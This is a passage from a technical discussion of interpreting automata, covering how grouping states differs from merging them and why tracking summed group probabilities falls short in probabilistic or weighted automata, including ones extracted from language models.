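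Grouping states, unlike merging them, keeps every state and transition, so a reader can check whether the states in a group behave alike. But nobody tested whether other readers would give the groups the same names. Groups would probably be harder to name in an automaton extracted from a language model, because its states may not match anything familiar.

A deterministic automaton is in one group of states at a time as it reads a string. In a non-deterministic probabilistic automaton, the probabilities of the states in a group add up to the probability that the hidden state is in that group. With three groups, a reader could follow three probabilities instead of 175. But these three usually aren't enough to calculate the group probabilities after the next symbol, which also depend on how the probability is spread within each group. If weights can be negative, large weights in a group may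 add up to zero, so the total doesn't show how much the group matters.
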